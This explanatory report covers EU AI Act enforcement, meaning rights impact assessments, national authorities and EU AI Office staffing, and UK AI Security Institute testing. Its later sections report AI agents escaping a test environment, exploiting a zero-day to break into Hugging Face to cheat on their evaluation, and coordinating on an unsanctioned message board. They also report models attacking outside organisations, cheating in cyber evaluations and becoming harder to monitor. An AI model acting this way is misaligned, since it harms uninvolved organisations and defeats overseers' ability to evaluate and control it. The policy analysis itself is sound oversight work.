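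The older assessment also covers some of what Article 27 omits. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the two assessments in 64 pages. Its data protection part addresses whether using the data is necessary and proportionate, and what the people concerned think. So a bank that takes both assessments seriously will have to consider whether it should use so much personal data, even if it doesn't consider whether it should score applicants by computer.

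### Who reads the result

The bank must send its results to the market surveillance authority, which for lending software is normally the financial supervisor. The bank doesn't have to wait for approval. The authority is a forum in the Data & Society sense, since it can demand documents and order corrections. But Article 27 doesn't require the authority to read the results or reply.

The penalties are also uncertain, because the Act's main list of finable offences includes deployers' duties under Article 26, on how they operate a system, but not their duty under Article 27 to assess its impact on fundamental rights. Each country therefore has to set its own penalty for a bank that never sends an assessment.

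The public sees little of this. A public body generally has to put a summary of its FRIA in the EU database, but a bank doesn't have to. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, call the FRIA a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond the template, and fear that it will encourage a "tick box culture". They want deployers to involve the people affected, explain how they dealt with objections, and remain open to not using the system.

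One example is RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prison system has used since 2009 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. The estimates influence decisions on parole and temporary release. For years the authorities didn't tell prisoners about the system, and journalists and researchers had to uncover how it worked. Outside studies with limited samples found that it tended to overestimate the risk. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the prison service would have to tell prisoners that it uses such a system, but they would have no general right to see the assessment.

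Russo Botero and Scott admit that participation needs extra money. The Act provides no funding for it, so deployers would have to pay the people they consult or rely on those who can afford to take part unpaid.

### The draft template

Deployers must use an official template for the notification. According to the European Commission's notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office drafted the template with input from FRA, which had earlier asked for clear guidance on these assessments. Its questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need a FRIA, when they should do it, and how it relates to the provider's duties. An online version will follow once the Commission has adopted the template.

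Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the template on one of their own systems. If too many apply, it may select a balanced mix of countries, uses and organisation sizes.

The trial should show how long the form takes and which questions people misunderstand. The AI Office would learn more if it also gave several teams the same system and compared their answers. Bank staff who have never assessed fundamental rights may disagree with one another as often as the food inspectors that Raji and colleagues describe. Volunteers are likely to be more careful than the average deployer.

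### The case for and against the delay

The rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year late. In the amending law, the European Parliament and Council give two main reasons for the delay: the standards were not ready, and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. Starting on time would have raised costs, because companies would have had to guess how to comply, and authorities in different countries might have judged the same product differently.

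This is a good argument in the software company's case but a weaker one in the bank's, because an assessment of people's rights doesn't depend on technical standards. The bank mostly needed the template, which the AI Office published in draft more than three months after the duty was originally supposed to begin. Still, element (d) relies on information that the provider doesn't have to supply until the high-risk rules apply, so an earlier start for deployers alone would have led to some thin assessments. An earlier start would have made more sense for public bodies that build their own systems, as Amsterdam did, since they already have the information.

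Digital rights groups opposed the delay. *AI Omnibus*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), argues that the change postpones much-needed protection and that lawmakers made it without a proper impact assessment or public consultation. ECNL also expects providers to rush non-compliant systems onto the market before the new date.

Under the transitional provisions, a high-risk system already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. If a software company sells a credit program to one bank in November 2027, it can apparently sell the unchanged program to another in 2029 without either bank needing a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged, but there is no such deadline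 for systems used by private lenders.

Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Lenders retrain credit models as the economy changes, and vendors will want to call each retraining minor. Canada's exemption for old systems raises the same question. In the EU, staff at the market surveillance authority will have to check whether changes described as minor really are.

### Which authorities exist

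Every member state had to name its market surveillance and notifying authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU*, a study published that October, found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. It also found that their plans tended to centralise the approval of notified bodies but divide market surveillance among several authorities. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

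The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries with both kinds of authority on 17 June 2026: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve others had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither.

| Country | Who does market surveillance | Legal position in June 2026 |
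|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | The Commissioner of Communications, who is also the notifying authority | In place |
| Italy | The National Cybersecurity Agency | In place |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | In place, with a central AI office due by August |
| Finland | Several existing bodies, including the energy and medicines agencies | In place since January 2026 |
| Spain | A dedicated AI agency founded in 2023, with sector authorities | Notifying authority still in a draft law |
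| Germany | The Federal Network Agency | Draft law, awaiting both chambers of parliament |
| Netherlands | Ten sector authorities, two of them coordinating | Draft law |

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, is more positive. It concludes from a Commission list that every country complied, which is hard to reconcile with the other two counts. CMS expects the final list to include financial, insurance, electoral and judicial authorities, so the figure is a better indication of how widely countries could spread the work than of who is ready to do it.

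Legal designation is also a poor measure of readiness. The Institute's overview, which records legal status but not headcounts, lists Spain as incomplete because it lacks a notifying authority, even though Spain has had a specialised agency since 2023. Ireland is listed as complete, but a regulator there could have its new powers and no employees who can examine a credit model.

The gaps also affect other bodies. All 27 countries have named authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. If an equality body suspects that the bank's program discriminates, it can request the documents that the AI Act requires. Since the 2026 amendments, it has to send this request to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the bank or the software company if necessary. In a country with no market surveillance authority, the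 equality body can use only the powers it has under other laws.

According to the European Commission's page *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, a country that misses the deadline may face a formal infringement procedure. Such procedures are slow, and a court ruling wouldn't provide trained staff. Some authorities had begun work by November 2026. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that national representatives met that month and shared their countries' experiences of market surveillance and of enforcing the Act's bans.

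### How many people it would take

Article 70 of the Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, staff and technical resources, but sets no minimum. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that each member state would need 1 to 25 full-time equivalents, depending on what it already had. Across all 27 member states, that comes to between 27 and 675 full-time equivalents.

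The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such studies, gave a negative opinion on the draft, but the published version kept the same staffing range. Even the upper figure of 25 people looks low for a large country. With that many, Germany would have fewer staff for this work than New York City's consumer department has enforcement lawyers.

The estimate also doesn't include staff to read FRIAs, because it was made before lawmakers added Article 27, which requires them. The Commission's 2021 proposal required users of high-risk systems to supervise them, monitor them and keep minimal records. Several organisations had asked for rights assessments during the consultation, but the Commission left them out.

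Suppose a medium-sized country receives 2,000 FRIAs in the first year, and an official needs one day to check each. At 200 working days a year, that takes ten people. If 5% of the assessments look bad enough to investigate, and each investigation takes 20 days, the authority needs another ten people. That would leave five of its 25 posts for all its other work, including examining providers' conformity assessments and answering complaints.

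An authority could save time by reading only a sample of the forms, or by using software to flag incomplete ones. Either would be better than waiting for complaints, which is what New York's regulator did. But an authority with only one or two people could do little more than file the forms.

### One authority or many

Germany plans to concentrate most supervision in the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms and energy. The draft law that its cabinet adopted in February 2026 would make the agency both market surveillance and notifying authority. Ireland instead gave new powers to 15 existing bodies. The Irish government said Ireland was among the few countries fully ready to enforce the Act (Euronews, 2025).

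A single authority can put its few AI specialists in one team, who can apply what they learn from a hiring program to a credit program. Companies also know whom to call and are less likely to get conflicting answers. If Ireland had 25 extra people, the top of the Commission's range, an equal split would give each of its 15 bodies fewer than two.

Sector regulators know the businesses they supervise better than a central authority would. A financial supervisor already inspects the bank, understands why it refuses loans, and has powers the bank takes seriously. A central authority would have to learn about banks, hospitals and schools from scratch. This is probably why the Act assigns banks' AI systems to financial supervisors.

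But a financial supervisor mostly worries about whether banks will get their money back. A program that refuses loans to too many immigrants who would repay them costs the bank some profit without endangering it, so the supervisor has less reason to notice. The equality body would care more, but it has to get the documents through the supervisor. Sector knowledge is therefore more useful for judging whether a program works than whether it is fair.

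In most countries, it seems most sensible for sector regulators to make the decisions and for one central team to lend them specialists. Ireland named its 15 authorities first and planned to have a National AI Office as central coordinator a year later, by August 2026. In the Dutch draft, the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate coordinate the other authorities. Coordination also takes staff time, and it works only if the central team has specialists to lend.

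Under the 2026 amendments, if a company sold the bank a credit program built on the company's own general-purpose AI model, the EU's AI Office would supervise the company, while the national authority would still supervise the bank. A national authority that suspects the company of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. Meanwhile, the bank could keep using the program unless the national authority found fault with the bank's own conduct.

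The Act requires authorities to work impartially, but Hungary made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority. A minister responsible for business growth may hesitate to withdraw a local company's product, and could find it even harder to act against another ministry. Canada's department heads are in a similar position because they check their own departments.

### Sandboxes compete for the same specialists

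Each country must also have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company develops or tests a new system with the authority's help before selling it. The software company might use one to find out whether it can lawfully add applicants' shopping records to its credit program.

The company and the authority first agree on a plan, which may include tests on real applicants. If the trial uses personal data, the data protection authority has to take part, and the financial supervisor would probably join for a credit program. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance. As long as the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the trial. Bad guidance could therefore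 leave applicants with less protection.

Sandbox trials need experienced staff. If each trial takes half of one person's time for a year, ten trials take five people, or a fifth of the staff the Commission estimates for even the best-resourced country. The trials would also start only four months before the first FRIAs fall due, and the same specialists would have to handle both. Managers could easily give the trials priority, because a company in a sandbox will ask when it can expect an answer, while a rejected loan applicant may not know that the authority exists.

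Sandboxes give officials access to systems during development, and they could train staff who have never examined a model. But they create a conflict of interest if the authority later has to act against a product that its own employees helped to design. The authority could reduce that conflict by assigning different people to the investigation, but one with two specialists may not have anyone else to send. The Act allows countries to run a sandbox jointly, so small countries can avoid part of the expense.

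## The EU AI Office: a small staff supervising frontier model developers

The European Commission supervises the companies behind the largest general-purpose AI models itself, through its AI Office in Brussels, rather than leaving them to the national authorities that supervise banks and their software. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to fine developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, demand documents from them and test their models. About 40 of its staff work in its AI safety unit.

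In July, shortly before those powers began, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI about its safety practices, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

### What the developers must do

The Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. Each provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

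The second level applies to the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm that the Act calls systemic risk. The risks include cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a model acting outside human control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

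A Code of Practice fills in the details, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Code isn't legally binding (DLA Piper, 2025), but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show compliance another way. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

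Under the safety chapter, a company writes down how much risk it will accept, assesses each model against that limit and sends the AI Office a report. The company can release the model without the Office's approval, just as the bank can go ahead after submitting its rights assessment.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers go from asking questions to taking a model off the market.

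| Article | Power | What it could mean for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The developer hands over the test results behind a safety claim |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with its own staff or outside experts | The developer gives access to the model, if necessary including its source code |
| 93 | Request measures | The developer reduces a risk, or restricts, withdraws or recalls the model |
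| 101 | Fine | The developer pays up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An evaluation under Article 92 normally follows a request for documents, when the answers aren't enough to judge whether the company complies. The Commission can also order one to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission can also interview company staff.

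According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request. The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. A developer with €20 billion in yearly sales could face a fine of up to €600 million, about a thousand times what a year-long violation of New York City's hiring law could cost an employer.

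### How many people work there

The Office took about two years to reach the staff size the Commission had announced for its launch. In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would start work with more than 140 staff (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). That December the German MEP Axel Voss, who had worked on the Act in parliament, wrote in an opinion article, *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), that the Office had around 85 staff, with only about 30 working on the Act.

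The Office had more than 100 people a year after its launch, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, and Transformer put the number at more than 125 by autumn 2025. It had more than 140 by mid-2026, according to a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

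These totals cover the whole Office, whose six units also deal with robotics, health care and "AI for societal good". The AI safety unit is much smaller. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff in late July. Virkkunen's reply put the figure at over 40, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the New York Times found about 40 in September.

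McNeil reported that at the end of July the Commission also presented 38 additional people who would monitor AI companies. If all of them had joined the safety unit, it would have doubled in size. But the New York Times still counted about 40 people there two months later, so most of the 38 probably were already in the unit, had not yet arrived, or worked elsewhere in the Office.

Nair reported for the news site Forkast that the Office was recruiting about 40 contract staff, including technologists and lawyers, with applications due by 8 September 2026. But its duties have also grown. In November 2025 it planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a sandbox, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. Staff who supervise a chatbot or run a sandbox may add little to the Office's capacity to examine frontier models.

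If ten developers each released four major models a year, and half of the 36 people did nothing but examine them, each model would get 90 days of one person's time, assuming 200 working days a year. That is enough to read a company's report closely and repeat some of the tests, but it would leave little time for an incident involving hundreds of agents.

### The demands for more staff

Voss wanted more than 200 people by the end of 2025 in just two units, A2 and A3, which handle compliance and safety. He based the number on the 200 staff Virkkunen had promised the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is a benchmark rather than an estimate of the Office's workload. Supervising a few dozen model developers may take fewer people than supervising online platforms, or it may take more, because the Office has to test models as well as read reports.

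In 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts sent the Commission an open letter asking for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short report on a Czech site. The report compares this number with the 36 officials, so the letter seems to be about that smaller team rather than the whole Office, which already had more than 140 people by mid-2026.

Growing from 36 to 160 by 2030, as requested in the letter, would mean increasing staff by about 45% a year. That is slightly faster than the whole Office grew between Voss's count and Virkkunen's, which was roughly 40% a year, and the new hires would be the specialists who are hardest to find. Voss's target was far more ambitious, and the Office missed it by a wide margin, with fewer than 200 people across all its units in mid-2026.

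### Why hiring is slow

Transformer reported in 2025 that the office's recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, so this is a good salary in most fields, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. The Commission's fixed pay scales leave it little room to offer more to a candidate it particularly wants.

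Recruitment also takes several months, and some candidates accept another job while they wait. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, and Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer about two further obstacles. The Commission hires only EU citizens and faces some political pressure to balance nationalities, though Baneth doubts that any fixed rule requires this. Many qualified Europeans have also moved to the United States or would rather live in London or Paris than in Brussels.

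The British government's AI Security Institute, which had around 250 people in August 2025, can hire people of most nationalities for many technical jobs and pay them more than the usual civil service rates. At least two people left the AI Office to join it that year. Its initial funding was £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million.

Senior posts were among the slowest to fill. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticized the Office for having no head of AI safety or lead scientific adviser more than 100 days into its setup. Applications for the adviser post closed in December 2024, but both posts were still vacant in autumn 2025. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

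The pay gap explains only part of the hiring difficulty. The safety unit attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute who could presumably have earned more at an AI company. A faster procedure would cost little and might keep some of the candidates who now give up. The citizenship rule is a harder problem, because it shrinks the pool of candidates however well or quickly the Commission hires.

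Contractors can fill part of the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for outside firms to help the Office monitor compliance and assess the risks of models. These firms can set their own salaries, but some may also want work from the developers, so the Office would have to check for the same conflict of interest that affects New York's bias auditors.

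### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment. According to Stan, the models reached the internet by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in another company's program. They then broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's service. Stan says they did this to cheat on their own evaluation.

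*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators scored them, more than stealing the answers.

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations.

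The AI Act may not cover models that are still being tested. It names loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that developers must reduce, but Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release, and both companies' models were in tests. According to Uuk, the New York Times called this a murky area for enforcement. Constantin (2026) also reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contested the Act's reach.

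The exemption made sense when lawmakers wrote it. A university that trains a model for an experiment shouldn't need a compliance department, and a model that never leaves the laboratory can't hurt a consumer. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and OpenAI hadn't planned to test its agents on Hugging Face.

However, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* noted in discussing Anthropic's Mythos model that the Act addresses systemic risks over a model's entire life, including the first stage of training. On this view, the AI Office has a legal basis to seek some oversight before release if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently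 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The two provisions are hard to apply together. If the exemption covers everything before release, a developer could neglect the risks of its next model for months and start complying only on the day of release. If the duty also applies before release, the exemption has no effect for the companies that do the most dangerous testing. A compromise would leave the tests exempt but let the Office ask, once a model is on the market, how its developer controlled the risks during testing. This would cover models that OpenAI and Anthropic release in Europe, but not models that a company keeps for its own use.

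Much therefore depends on which models were already on sale in the EU in July, because the exemption only covers the time before release. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission declined to say which versions are available there. OpenAI could also point out that the break-in happened before the Commission had its powers, although the duties had applied since August 2025.

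OpenAI seems to have treated the break-in as at least partly covered by the law. It notified the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### What the Commission asked

The Commission first used its powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv reported that Virkkunen wouldn't name the companies. In September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told journalists that it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order".

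In early October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks incidents with AI agents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

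The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December both companies had replied and the Commission was assessing their answers. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson saying, more cautiously, that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". No company had paid a fine or changed a model on the Commission's orders.

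Five months from a break-in to a possible investigation isn't slow for a regulator with new powers and a disputed legal basis, but model developers move faster. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. People in many countries were already using GPT-6 Astra while the Commission was still asking about earlier models.

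### Do the companies grade themselves?

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the EU's heads of government about enforcement of the Act. Two MEPs and several researchers joined them, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, the signatories argued that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They asked for the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in tests. They also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

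In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) thinks that access and staff alone wouldn't solve the problem. Under the Code, companies must disclose information at specified steps, but they mostly decide what is relevant and how to describe it. One of her examples is how OpenAI tested Astra for dangerous abilities. The model sometimes refused a task, which left testers unable to tell whether it could do it. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes.

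Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50. It scores 80% if refusals count as successes, 30% if they count as failures, and 60% if the tester leaves them out. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, and the company disclosed it. But an official comparing two companies' scores needs to know which rule each used, and the Code doesn't require a company to present the rule as a choice.

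Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers make such judgements. Each company would have to record what it decided at each point and why. The Office wouldn't prescribe the decisions, but it could see which companies regularly differ from the rest. This would require few resources and help a small staff decide where to look. It wouldn't help against a company that records its choices accurately but misreports its results, so the letter's demand for verification seems more urgent.

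Agents pose a further difficulty because they act over long periods without much supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use, and that a regulator who checks from time to time isn't equipped to oversee agents or step in when they go wrong. It adds that governments currently struggle to pay for the expertise this would take. The break-in supports the paper on at least one point, since even an honest document about the model's abilities wouldn't have shown an official that hundreds of agents were exchanging messages.

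The Commission says it doesn't have to take the companies' word. Regnier said in September that it can now evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, recall a model. Virkkunen had told parliament that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary. People who work with AI companies can also report violations confidentially through the Office's online tool, so the Office can learn things that a company leaves out of its reports.

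Most of this reply is about the Commission's powers, while the critics doubt that it has the staff to use them. The critics disagree about the remedy, and Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the companies. Voss, who had asked for 200 staff two years earlier, said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was still "not on the level" he would like.

The Commission could answer part of the criticism with the staff it has. Forty people can't repeat every test in every report, but they could use Article 92 to repeat a few from each company's report, chosen without warning.

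## The UK AI Security Institute: government testing without a licensing law

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models before and after release. No law requires companies to give them access, and they can't stop a release whatever they find. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can order a developer to open a frontier model for testing, but only about 40 people work in its safety unit.

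The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI says its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its staff study whether models can help with cyberattacks, manipulate people, copy themselves or evade human control, and how well companies' safeguards work. They advise ministers and companies but don't license or fine anyone.

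### Staff and money

The government set up the institute in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million in initial funding. It relaunched the taskforce that November at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety because, as the institute tells job applicants, government needed its own technical expertise. In February 2025, ministers changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) links the change to a stronger focus on national security.

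In May 2024 the institute had just over 30 technical researchers. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, and by June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff. If the rest of the institute grew at the same rate, it now employs about 280 people. The UK government (2025) calls the institute's testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body.

The institute receives £66 million a year. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread that over three years, the yearly budget would rise by about 60%. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. The facilities are probably more useful for its own research and for testing downloadable models than for testing a company's unreleased model, which usually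 runs on the company's servers.

### Hiring outside the usual rules

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, which takes time. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, that the people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The law lets the Commission exempt some appointments from open competition. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) describes the arrangement the two bodies worked out, called "Class Approvals". The institute may fill a limited number of certain types of post without open competition, as long as candidates pass technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitors the appointments and publishes the senior ones.

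The exceptions cover leaders as well as junior researchers. In April 2025 the institute used them to appoint a head of testing and a head of alignment, each for 24 months (Civil Service Commission, 2025).

Pay works differently too. Tech Nation's job advertisement *Cyber Security researcher* lists packages from £65,000 to £145,000. More than half of the highest package is a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230, added to a base salary of £68,770. Unlike the EU's AI Office, the institute can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality.

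Even the top package is far below what the leading companies pay, but technical pay doesn't strain the institute's budget. If an average technical employee costs £130,000 a year including pension, 100 of them cost £13 million, about a fifth of the £66 million budget.

Fast hiring on short contracts has drawbacks. Someone who joins from OpenAI on a two-year appointment may soon want another job at the company whose models they have been testing. Staff also leave, including Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist in the summer of 2026 but was listed on its careers page as the former chief scientist by November.

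### From agreement to report

The institute needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model. It has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Because no law sets the terms of access, the institute and each company have to agree on them, including which version the testers get, how long they can use it, and what they may publish.

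The company then gives the institute a pre-release version, sometimes with its safeguards switched off so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, the testing on a simulated network ran from 10 to 13 November 2026.

The institute's staff put large sets of questions to a model and score the answers automatically. They also give it longer tasks to complete as an agent, and test whether its safeguards hold. A New York Times reporter watched four experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, republished in The Star, 2026). Staff also test for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotaging safety research.

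A score alone can overstate or understate what a model can do. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a model that appears to have solved a problem may only have got around it. Tests with small computing budgets can understate a model's ability, because a model that fails with an hour's computing may succeed with a day's. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) covers a briefing in which the institute advised readers to interpret every result in light of the computing budget behind it. Staff therefore read records of what the agents did as well as the scores, and the institute has published software to help other evaluators do the same.

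The company can use the findings to fix a weakness or strengthen a safeguard before launch, or it can release the model unchanged. The institute publishes some of its results, as it did after testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart in late 2024. It studied more than 30 systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

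### The November 2026 network test

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The designers planted a weakness for the model to find in earlier networks, but not in Zero Energy.

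| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his team had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concluded that the models could compromise a better-secured network without human help, and that cyber capability had advanced rapidly since April. It also said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability under the company's own safety framework.

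Twelve successes in 12 attempts are enough to show that the result was not luck. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would do this in about one of every 20 sets of 12 attempts. But the conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A criminal using the public version would face working safeguards and perhaps an alert defender, so the test is better evidence of what could happen if someone stole the model or got past its safeguards.

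Staff time can cost far more than computing in a test like this. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs used about $2,000 worth of computing. If four people at £130,000 a year spent five months on the network, their time cost more than £200,000. Both of the newest models solved it every time. The institute can still use it to compare models' speed and cost, but it will need another network to find out what they can't do.

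OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the tests, and the institute published its report on 1 December, roughly two weeks after the launch. OpenAI may well have seen the results earlier, but its customers and the companies that have to defend their networks had to wait for the report.

### When testing causes harm

During a routine cyber evaluation at the institute in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and changed its security. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had carried out an attack that nobody had asked for. In an update on the security changes, it acknowledged that work remained.

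The institute was right to disclose what happened, and as a voluntary body it did not have to, but it was still reviewing its own work. A government that wants to test AI systems for dangerous abilities needs security engineers as well as evaluators, and perhaps an outsider to check the laboratory.

### What a company can refuse

A company could decline to submit its next model, or offer it only two days before launch, and the institute would have no legal remedy. It also cannot demand access to a model that a company uses only internally. This gap is serious because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing. Some companies have let the institute test the systems that monitor their internal AI agents, but they could withdraw that access too.

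Downloadable models are an exception because anyone can test them once they are released. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, when it was already too late to change the release.

Companies have had reasons to cooperate so far. They get free testing from people with access to national security expertise, and they can tell customers that a government has examined the model. A developer that expects a bad result, or is racing a competitor, has less to gain, so the developers who most need testing may be the hardest to persuade.

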